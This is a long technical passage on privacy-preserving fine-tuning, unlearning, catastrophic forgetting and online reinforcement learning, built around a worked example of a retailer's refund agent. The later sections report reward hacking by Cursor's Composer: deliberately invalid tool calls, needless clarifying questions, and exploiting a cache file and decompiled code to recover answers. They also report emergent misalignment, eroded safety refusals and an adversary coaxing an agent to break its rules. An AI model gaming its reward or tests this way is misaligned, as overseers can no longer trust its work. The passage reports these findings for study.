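Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights, then tried to tell records in its training data from other records. A score of 0.5 on their test is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On text unlike the model's original training data, their strongest attack averaged 0.98 without differential privacy, 0.73 at ε = 8 and 0.61 at ε = 0.1. (In a fair test, ε = 0.1 should limit the score to about 0.53, so the design of the attack probably accounts for some of the 0.61.)

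That attack used a second model trained on similar private data, which an outsider would rarely have. When the attacker could compare the fine-tuned model only with the original, the average fell from 0.88 without differential privacy to 0.51 at ε = 8. So even a weak formal guarantee can stop some realistic attacks.

Differential privacy makes it harder for a model to learn facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. They then had the model write about the same topics and measured the share of its claims that were correct.

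| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None on the new articles | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Training with differential privacy at ε = 8 did not improve the model on AI articles. Ramesh and colleagues had only 355 new AI and science articles, about as many examples as the retailer has. They mixed these with 20,000 other articles because differential privacy needs a large dataset.

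In a separate test, the much smaller GPT-2 was trained on invented facts repeated up to 60 times in each of 15 passes. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. That helps when the fact is a customer's phone number, but it is a problem when the model should learn the fact, such as how long a kettle's guarantee lasts.

Both models are old, and *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports a better balance between privacy and quality when only selected parts of a model receive the noisy updates. The retailer also wants its agent to learn to recognise faulty goods, a general skill that appears in every example and may survive noise better than a single fact. Still, these results favour keeping facts in documents and tools even when a company uses differential privacy.

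### Separating customers and keeping facts outside the model

A vendor that serves 200 shops can keep their secrets separate by giving each shop its own adapter, which is a set of extra weights. The shared model stays the same, and software loads the right shop's adapter for each conversation.

Adapters take up little storage. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, an adapter for a model with 1 billion weights had about 1 million, so 200 adapters would together take up about a fifth as much space as the model. The main drawback is that shops no longer benefit from one another's cases, and a small shop may have too few cases to train a good adapter. An adapter can also still leak one customer's details to another customer of the same shop.

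The separation fails if the software loads the wrong adapter or mixes up the training files. The software should therefore choose the adapter based on the logged-in account, never on text in the conversation. Yan and colleagues propose labelling every trace with the business it belongs to, and enforcing limits on access and storage time before the trace reaches the training data. They have not measured how many leaks this would prevent.

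The agent can look up facts about individual customers in a database, so those facts don't need to be in any model's weights. The database checks permissions and returns only the current customer's records. An employee can correct or delete an entry immediately, and the next lookup reflects the change.

This moves part of the risk to the tool. If the agent can read every customer's orders, a shopper might trick it into opening someone else's, so the database itself has to restrict access to the shopper's own orders. Lookup results also end up in traces, so the retailer has to redact them before training.

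Business rules can stay outside the model too. The refund tool can return "no return needed" without telling the agent about the $15 limit. A fraudster could still discover the limit by claiming refunds for items at $14 and $16. The retailer can make this harder by watching for repeated claims.

### Deleting what a model has learned

If a record gets through, or a customer exercises the right to erasure, the company may have to remove the record's influence from a model. The dependable methods either retrain the affected weights without the record or discard those weights.

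| Method | What it removes | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the original model | All influence of the record on the new weights | A complete fine-tuning run | Copies in logs, invented cases or the reward model |
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | The same, if the checkpoint predates the record's first use | Repeating every later round | An incomplete history may lead to the wrong checkpoint |
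| Discard an adapter | Everything that adapter learned | Its improvements disappear until a new one is ready | The shared model may also have trained on the record |
| Approximate unlearning | Often only the model's tendency to repeat the record | Usually much less computing than retraining | The information may return |

Suppose the retailer used a customer's case in the third of five rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint. To remove the case's influence, the retailer would have to go back to the checkpoint from the second round and repeat the last three rounds without the case. If the case also helped train the reward model or generate invented examples, the retailer would have to rebuild those without it first.

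*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data, and calls it computationally infeasible for large language models. This is true for a developer that must repeat training on much of the web. But the retailer's tickets affected only a small adapter, so the retailer can discard it and train another on 359 examples. It should then repeat its leakage tests, because Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some people's records could expose others.

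Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. A typical method trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability while preserving its other answers. The model may then pass a test that prompts it for the deleted fact, even though much of the information is still in its weights.

Compressing a model can bring back information it was trained to forget. Companies often store each weight in 4 bits to save memory, which rounds it to one of a few values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this restored up to 83% of the forgotten information. In a model with 8 billion weights, an unlearning update may change each weight by about 0.000001, while the rounding steps are about 0.00084 wide, so most weights round to the same value as before. *DurableUn* (2026) warns that a model can pass a privacy audit at full precision while the compressed version that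 customers use fails it.

*KUDA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model after unlearning can also restore what the company tried to remove, even if the fine-tuning uses only data the company kept. A company that retrains every few weeks could therefore bring back a deleted customer's details in an ordinary update, without anyone attacking the model.

Newer methods do better on some of these tests. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression left a measure of word-for-word recall at 0.9 on books but raised it from 1.1 to 5.8 on news. It also raised a measure of remembered knowledge about the news from about 19 to 29. *BLADE* (2026) left far less of the deleted information in direct tests than the methods it was compared with, but its results worsened after one pass of training on the deleted data. An attacker who already has that data may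 gain little from retraining the model on it, but the change suggests that some of the information was still in the model.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers the model's internal signals away from the unwanted information while the model runs. The method doesn't change the weights, so there is no weight change for compression to undo, but anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the steering. Such methods can reduce the risk while a company prepares a clean replacement, but they are a poor basis for telling a customer that the model no longer contains their data.

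### A combination for the retailer

The retailer's 360 examples might contain 1,800 identifiers. It should search the examples for details held in its order system, then run a language model on its own computers to find the other identifiers. If both steps together find 99%, 18 identifiers remain. Having staff then read every example would take 30 hours at five minutes each. If they catch 60% of the remaining identifiers, about seven will be left.

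Staff should rewrite or leave out cases whose circumstances could let someone recognise the customer. The retailer can then train an adapter on the cleaned cases, including canaries to test for memorisation. It can keep customer details, refund limits and fraud rules in tools that check permissions. Before each reply goes out, a program can block any phone number, email address or account number that doesn't belong to the current customer or the retailer, though it would miss a reworded complaint from the training cases.

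Differential privacy is probably not worthwhile with so few examples. It would make more sense if the retailer's vendor trained a shared model on hundreds of thousands of cases, provided that the privacy guarantee covered each shopper rather than each case.

The retailer should also keep the original model and a list of the cases behind each adapter. When a customer asks for deletion, the retailer can remove the case, train and test a new adapter, and destroy the old one within the month allowed for a response. If the old adapter is revealing someone's details, the retailer should switch it off immediately and run the original model with written instructions and extra human review until the replacement is ready.

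## Retraining in batches without losing earlier abilities

After cleaning its records and checking which ones it may use, the retailer has 360 cases about disputed faults. It also has pairs of replies that employees compared, ratings from customers, and refund cases that a program can score. Each kind of record suits a different training method. With any of these methods, training the model to get better at recognising faulty kettles may make it worse at work it used to do well.

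### Matching the method to the records

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) suits corrected answers. When a reviewer rewrites a wrong approval as a refusal, training goes through the refusal word by word and makes each word more probable given the words before it. The penalty that it reduces is

−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the case, y_t is word number t of the corrected reply, and y_<t stands for the words before it. SFT can teach replies that the model would rarely have written by itself.

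Direct preference optimization (DPO) suits pairs in which a person preferred one reply to another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, which rewards good answers and penalises distance from a reference model. The best policy under that objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward r gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given request. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the shared term cancels and no separate reward model is necessary. The loss for one pair is

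L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before training, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the rejected one. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable training has made a reply. The function σ comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, and β sets how far the model has to move to satisfy a preference.

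At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of a correct refusal and halves that of the wrong approval, a fourfold shift in their ratio. With β = 1, the loss drops to 0.22. With β = 0.1, it drops only to 0.63, and reaching 0.22 would take about a millionfold shift. Over 100 words, that requires a shift of only 15% per word. Still, a low β lets the model move much further from its starting point.

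The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two replies, so it can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor. This matters for reviewers' corrections, which may be unlike anything the model writes. If the pairs didn't come from the reference model, Rafailov and colleagues advise training the reference model on the preferred replies first.

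ORPO, which Airbnb used, combines both steps. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives its loss as

L = −log p_w − λ log σ( log[p_w / (1 − p_w)] − log[p_l / (1 − p_l)] )

where p_w and p_l are the average probabilities per word of the preferred and rejected replies. The first term is supervised training on the preferred reply. The second compares the odds of the two replies, and λ sets its weight. According to *ORPO* (2024), a ratio of plain probabilities would suppress rejected replies too strongly when combined with supervised training. ORPO needs no reference model, which saves memory, but it also means that nothing in the loss holds the model close to its earlier version.

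Customers' ratings rarely come in pairs, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) presents a method designed for single ratings. It measures how much training has raised a reply's probability, compares this with the average change across replies, and pushes good replies above the average and bad ones below it. Across models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though each pair was split into two separate labels for KTO. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which helps when most feedback is complaints. KTO doesn't correct biased ratings, so the retailer still needs its date check.

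Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a program can score the outcome. The agent attempts the same case several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. GRPO, a common version, calculates that average within each group of attempts. The retailer could use reinforcement learning to train its agent on the 14-day rule, with saved order records and a test copy of the refund tool.

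| Record | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's corrected reply | SFT | Can pull the model far from its own way of writing |
| A preferred and a rejected reply | DPO or ORPO | Needs two replies to the same request |
| A single thumbs up or down | KTO | Learns the customers' biases |
| A case that a program can score | Reinforcement learning | Needs a safe place to practise and a reward that is hard to game |

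A company that uses both SFT and reinforcement learning should normally start with SFT. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changes weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and argues that SFT can therefore overwrite what the model learned through reinforcement learning.

### Low-rank adapters

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes a model's weights and adds small trainable matrices (tables of numbers) to each layer. For example, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. The number of trained values is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large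 Language Models*, 2023), which here is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.8% of the number in W.

The low rank limits how the model can change, because every adjustment to W must be a combination of just 16 patterns. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on programming instructions scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with a rank-64 adapter, and 0.414 when training changed all the weights. On maths, training with a rank-256 adapter led to about as much forgetting as changing all the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found more forgetting at higher ranks.

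An adapter that forgets less may also learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older model, on one task after another. Full fine-tuning lost 19.9% on earlier tasks, while the LoRA adapter lost only 0.6%. But full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so a company that looked only at forgetting would have picked the less accurate model.

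Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, the documentation for a commercial training service, recommends a learning rate for LoRA about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. The primer also reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning, even at small ranks.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new material. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measure it with two numbers. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the drop is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks.

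The retailer needs a limit on how much accuracy can fall on each important task, as well as a limit on the average fall. Suppose its new version improves from 60% to 80% at recognising faults, but its accuracy on four other tasks falls by 0, 1, 6 and 10 points. The average fall is 4.25 points, much smaller than the 20-point gain. But if the ten-point fall is in handling injuries, the retailer shouldn't release the model.

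Over several rounds of training, a model can improve at a task and then lose the improvement. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, use

F = 1/(K − 1) × Σ ( max M_{j,k} − M_{K,k} ), summed over tasks k = 1 to K − 1

where M_{j,k} is the score on task k after round j, K is the last round, and the maximum covers the rounds since the model trained on task k. If fault recognition scores 80% after the first round, 84% after the second and 76% after the third, the model has forgotten 8 points. A comparison with the first round alone would show only 4.

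Multiple-choice tests can miss forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that most losses appeared when models had to write something, such as code or a solution to a maths problem, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The retailer should therefore test its agent on complete cases, because a model that can still pick the right policy from a list may no longer be able to carry out a refund. It also can't rely on the size of the weight changes or the loss on the new task as a warning during training, because neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

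### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because it keeps a model closer to its original behaviour. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a larger robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

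Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving earlier abilities almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved it with substantial forgetting, most of all in maths.

Their explanation depends on the training data being on-policy, meaning that the model wrote the answers itself during training. Suppose the retailer's model approves a late return 50% of the time, refuses it in its own usual wording 40% of the time, and refuses it in the wording employees prefer 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any refusal keeps the 4:1 ratio between the two wordings, so the model ends up using its own wording 80% of the time and the employees' wording 20% of the time. SFT on employees'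 replies pushes the model towards using their wording every time. Both models then follow the rule, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model and the second has one of 2.30.

To test this, *RL's Razor* used a small network that had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and could answer with any digit of the correct parity. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. When the researchers gave the small network supervised labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original answers, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers a model trains on, and SFT can gain the same advantage by training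 on suitable answers.

Chen and colleagues independently found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests, which also suggests that on-policy data is the cause. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass over the data, but having the original model write them only once wasn't enough.

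The retailer could copy this cheaply by having its agent draft several replies to each case and having reviewers keep a correct one or change only the part that was wrong. This may work better than having employees write every reply from scratch. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified model that even correct examples can cause forgetting if training also copies their style. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on a larger Qwen model's answers forgot less than a Gemma model trained on the same answers. The Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the reinforcement learning models on one unrelated science test.

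#### Replies and conflicting results

The most important reply comes from Joshi and colleagues, who argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen settings. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered SFT's score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on earlier abilities. They also reran the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on general knowledge. With better settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost almost nothing on other tasks. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model learned the new task less well.

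This weakens the case that a company needs reinforcement learning to avoid forgetting, but it doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, which already compared many settings on a smaller model. Models can also forget during reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models lost some problem-solving ability, and that replaying their earlier successful attempts preserved more of it.

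One result also appears to conflict with the KL explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than one trained with SFT alone, despite a larger KL divergence. However, the researchers tested one small model, applied reinforcement learning after SFT, and measured the divergence on old tasks. *RL's Razor* predicts forgetting from divergence on the new task, so both findings could be true.

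A sensible first step for the retailer is to tune SFT properly. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and a medium learning rate, then lowering the rate if earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points and raising it otherwise. They scored each setting by adding together the gain on the new task and the loss in earlier abilities. With four training runs instead of 21, their method found the best available settings on two tasks and came within 3 points of the best score on a third.

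### Self-distillation

Several methods from 2026 are designed to get the benefits of on-policy data, meaning text the model wrote itself, from ordinary worked examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. The "teacher" is given the request and a worked example, while the "student" is given only the request. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's.

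A Qwen model with 7 billion weights chose the right tool call 42% of the time without an example in its context window and 100% of the time with one. When trained by self-distillation, the model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, but when trained by SFT it lost each skill as it learned the next. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as SFT and four times as long. It also did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its context window.

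Self-distillation also taught facts well. On questions about disasters in 2025, it produced fully correct answers 89% of the time, compared with 80% for SFT. But an untrained model given the right article scored 91%, slightly higher than the best training method.

The researchers had chosen each method's settings by performance on the new task alone, which favours settings that make the model forget more. When Joshi and colleagues also took earlier abilities into account, SFT was competitive with self-distillation on science and tool use. Self-distillation kept a clear lead on bar exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points on the new task and lost 5.4 on earlier abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation was also less sensitive to the learning rate, which may justify its cost for a company that can't afford many trial runs.

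On-policy self-distillation can damage models that reason at length before answering. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models, giving the teacher full maths solutions as worked examples. All five got worse at competition maths. The smallest fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while another lost less than a point. A teacher that already has the solution is less likely to write "wait" or check a step, and the students learned to do this less. The damage was smaller when the teacher was given only the final answer. In one model, turning off the long reasoning during training avoided the damage.

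Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that self-distillation helped a reasoning model on medical questions, but they trained and tested the model on the same kind of task. A retailer whose agent reasons through difficult complaints should check that the agent still does so after training.

### Keeping old abilities without keeping old rules

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing older cases into the new training data. When Airbnb did this, its models improved on both old and recent cases. But with replay, a model also retains whatever it learned from the old cases, including rules that no longer apply.

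Suppose the retailer adds 1,000 older cases to its 360 new ones. About 30 of the older cases will be returns between day 15 and day 30, all of which the agent approved under the old 30-day rule. Perhaps 5 of these involved faulty goods, which the retailer still accepts. The other 25 are approvals of returns that the agent should now refuse. If the new data contains only 10 refusals of such returns, most of the examples will train the agent to approve them.

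Staff can drop those 25 cases or relabel them. To relabel a case, they have to change the approval to a refusal, replace the old policy text, remove the call that issued a return label, and rewrite the reply. If the old policy stays in the trace, the new example shows an agent reading "30 days" and refusing on day 20, which teaches it to ignore documents. A program that relabelled every approval after day 14 would wrongly change the 5 approvals for faulty goods to refusals, so a person should read all 30 cases.

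The retailer might benefit from keeping a few of the old cases in two versions, one where the document allows 30 days and the agent approves, and one where it allows 14 days and the agent refuses. Training on both could teach the agent to follow the current document, which would help the next time management changes the rule. The retailer would have to test this, since the 30-day version might also strengthen the old habit.

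A KL penalty can also preserve obsolete rules. Suppose the last checkpoint approves 95% of returns on day 20, a refusal scores 1 point higher than an approval, and β is 0.5. The best policy under the RLHF objective refuses only 28% of these returns, because the penalty keeps it close to the last checkpoint. If training starts instead from the original model, and that model approves half of these returns, the best policy refuses 88%. The retailer could also lower β, but that would loosen the limit on every other kind of change.

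This is one reason to restart from the original model rather than the last checkpoint. Restarting also undoes any forgetting from earlier rounds and makes it easier to leave out a customer's deleted case. However, the retailer has to keep every older example it still needs and train on all of them again, which is manageable with a small adapter and 1,360 cases. A company with millions of examples may prefer to continue from the last checkpoint, as Airbnb did, and restart only after a major change of policy.

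| Remedy | What it protects | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old cases | The abilities those cases show | Old rules return with them |
| A KL penalty | The reference model's general behaviour | It resists necessary changes as well |
| A low-rank adapter | The original weights | It may learn too little |
| A lower learning rate | Most earlier abilities | The new skill may improve more slowly |
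| Restarting from the original model | Everything the original model could do | Lessons from deleted training data disappear |

### Losing safety behaviour

A model can also lose its ability to refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks because fine-tuning often erodes this ability. They cite Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who found that even training data with no harmful content weakened models' refusals. Joshi and colleagues used the same two benchmarks, which were among the tests that accounted for most of the forgetting. The retailer should therefore include harmful requests in its release tests, even if all its training cases are about kettles.

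Narrow training can also make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself. For a retailer, the closest risk is training on replies that hide a fee or make a false promise, which might teach the agent to deceive customers in other ways.

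*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a related problem in agents that improve themselves. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, even when they ran on leading models. Agents therefore still need safety tests even when their weights stay fixed.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although the training cases differed considerably from the test. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits.

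That research concerned ethical conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about refunds. Still, it suggests including the reason for a decision in the retailer's corrected replies, for example that the order is 20 days old and the customer has described no fault. It also suggests testing on situations unlike the training cases, since a high score on familiar ones may not carry over.

### When to retrain

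A company can retrain on a fixed schedule, when it measures drift, or after a particular event. A fixed schedule makes it easy to have reviewers, testers and computing time ready. Zhao and colleagues designed Airbnb's process for weekly updates. But a fixed schedule can trigger training when there is little to learn, and every run risks making the model forget something or memorize a customer's details.

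Retraining in response to drift avoids unnecessary runs but depends on reliable measurement. Suppose the retailer's agent normally makes mistakes in 10% of cases, and staff review 400 random cases a week. If the retailer retrained whenever the error rate was 2 points higher than in an earlier sample of 400, chance alone would trigger retraining about one week in six. With 1,600 cases in each sample, this would happen in about 3% of comparisons, but each sample would take four weeks to collect. A drift trigger therefore works best for slow changes, such as a gradual shift in the product range.

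Sudden changes call for an event trigger, though if the return period changes, the retailer should still correct the document and the refund tool first. Some events, such as a switch to a different underlying model, do require new training, because the old adapter won't fit the new model's weights.

The retailer could decide whether to retrain every eight weeks, when it expects to have about 400 new examples of disputed faults. If better instructions had already fixed most of the errors and only 60 new examples remained, it would keep the current model and save those examples for the next batch.

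## Updating the agent continuously from live use

If the retailer retrains every eight weeks, its agent can repeat the same mistake for eight weeks. Continuous updating shortens that period by training the agent on its live work and releasing a new version every few hours or days. Researchers call this online RL when the training method is reinforcement learning. The training cases come from the retailer's customers, so a badly trained version makes its mistakes on real orders.

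### What changes when the training data is live

An agent that trains on saved cases can attempt each one many times. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from May 2026, the engineer Dmytro Dzhulgakov gives 16 or 128 attempts per task as examples. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the group's average is 0.75. GRPO compares each attempt with that average, so each success counts as +0.25 and each failure as -0.75.

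A live customer brings each case only once. A single success could mean that the agent did well or that the case was easy, so training has to estimate the expected score from other cases.

Feedback on live work also arrives late, and the model changes in the meantime. A customer may reopen a ticket three days after the agent closed it. By then a newer version is handling cases, and it might not have made that mistake.

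### The clipped update

Live systems often use policy-gradient methods. The model acts with some randomness, and training makes an action more probable if its reward was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. The coding company Cursor first used this on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple scheme that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is

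0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

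Acceptance is an imperfect target even for code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that focusing on it can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

Strictly, a policy gradient needs data from the version now in training. After each update, the cases that the previous version handled are slightly out of date. A common way to keep using them is the clipped objective, which for one action is

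L = min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new version divided by its probability under the version that took it. A, the advantage, measures how much better the result was than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Training adjusts the new version to increase L.

Suppose the retailer's agent had a 0.20 chance of asking a customer for a photo of a faulty kettle. It asked, and the case went better than expected, so A = 1. If training raises that chance to 0.30, ρ is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the limit is 1.2, so L is 1.2. L had already reached 1.2 when the chance was 0.24, so raising the chance further does not increase L for this case.

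If the case had gone badly, with A = −1, L would stop rising once the chance of the action fell to 0.16. But if training on other cases had raised that chance to 0.30, L would be −1.5. The formula doesn't clip that value, so training could still lower the chance.

Clipping limits how much training on one set of records can change the agent, but it does not limit the total change over many rounds. The next version starts with a chance of 0.24, and training on the new records it collects can raise that to 0.288. After eight rounds, the chance could be 0.86. A KL penalty against a fixed reference model discourages this gradual drift.

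### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described using live training, which it calls real-time RL, on Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the person using it is much harder to simulate. Training on live use avoids the need to simulate that person.

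At the start of each cycle, software in the user's editor records how people respond to Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes and generates) from interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights and runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of private engineering tasks. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

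Cursor has not published the full reward. It depends partly on the edits that Composer makes, and Federico Cassano, who leads the research on Composer 2, says in the interview that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with a response. Cursor reports these changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
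| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor measured these results itself and published them without the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. If the percentages are relative and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, the share would have fallen to about 9.7%. Randomly assigning users to versions is a sound way to learn whether a new version is better. But Cursor doesn't report a comparison between updating every five hours and training once on the same records, so these tests don't show that the frequent updates work better.

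### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, as engineers commonly do with faulty data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of solving a hard task. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no score because Cursor discarded the example. Training makes the scored failures less likely, so broken calls become more common by comparison. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. A broken call here would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for trying.

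The retailer could make the same mistake by leaving out every case that its agent hands over to a person. The agent would never be penalized for handing over a difficult customer, so it might start handing over easy ones too.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This behaviour was harder to spot than the first. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but did not publish the new formula.

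Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for an agent to get away with, because real users want their work done, whereas a simulated test only records a higher score. That argument depends on users noticing and disliking the failure. A programmer who gets a question instead of working code will probably object. The retailer's customer who gets a refund on day 20 won't, so the retailer would have to watch its approval rate, much as Cursor watched its editing rate.

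Simulated training has the same problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model, asked to rebuild a deleted feature, used a leftover cache file to work out what the missing function looked like. In another task, it decompiled Java code to recover the answer. Monitoring tools found both tricks and, unlike in live use, no customer was waiting for the result.

### Reusing each case several times

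The retailer can't collect billions of tokens in five hours, so it would have to learn more from each case. In June 2026, Fallah and colleagues published CLaaS (continual learning as a service), a system that attempts to do this. Like AReaL 2.0, it answers an existing agent's model calls and trains on the resulting records.

CLaaS runs two processes at once. One handles incoming cases with the newest version of the model and puts each case, with its reward, into a temporary store called the replay buffer. The other waits until the buffer holds enough cases, draws a random batch, updates a LoRA adapter using the clipped formula, and loads the new adapter into the running agent. A case can appear in many batches. CLaaS removes it after a set number of updates, or earlier if the buffer is full.

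Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B, which had to follow several complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. This attacker cut the untrained agent's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The agent then went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the attacker changed its messages as the agent improved. The table gives averages over nine runs.

| Method | Success on groups not yet reached | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all groups |
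|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier cases in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

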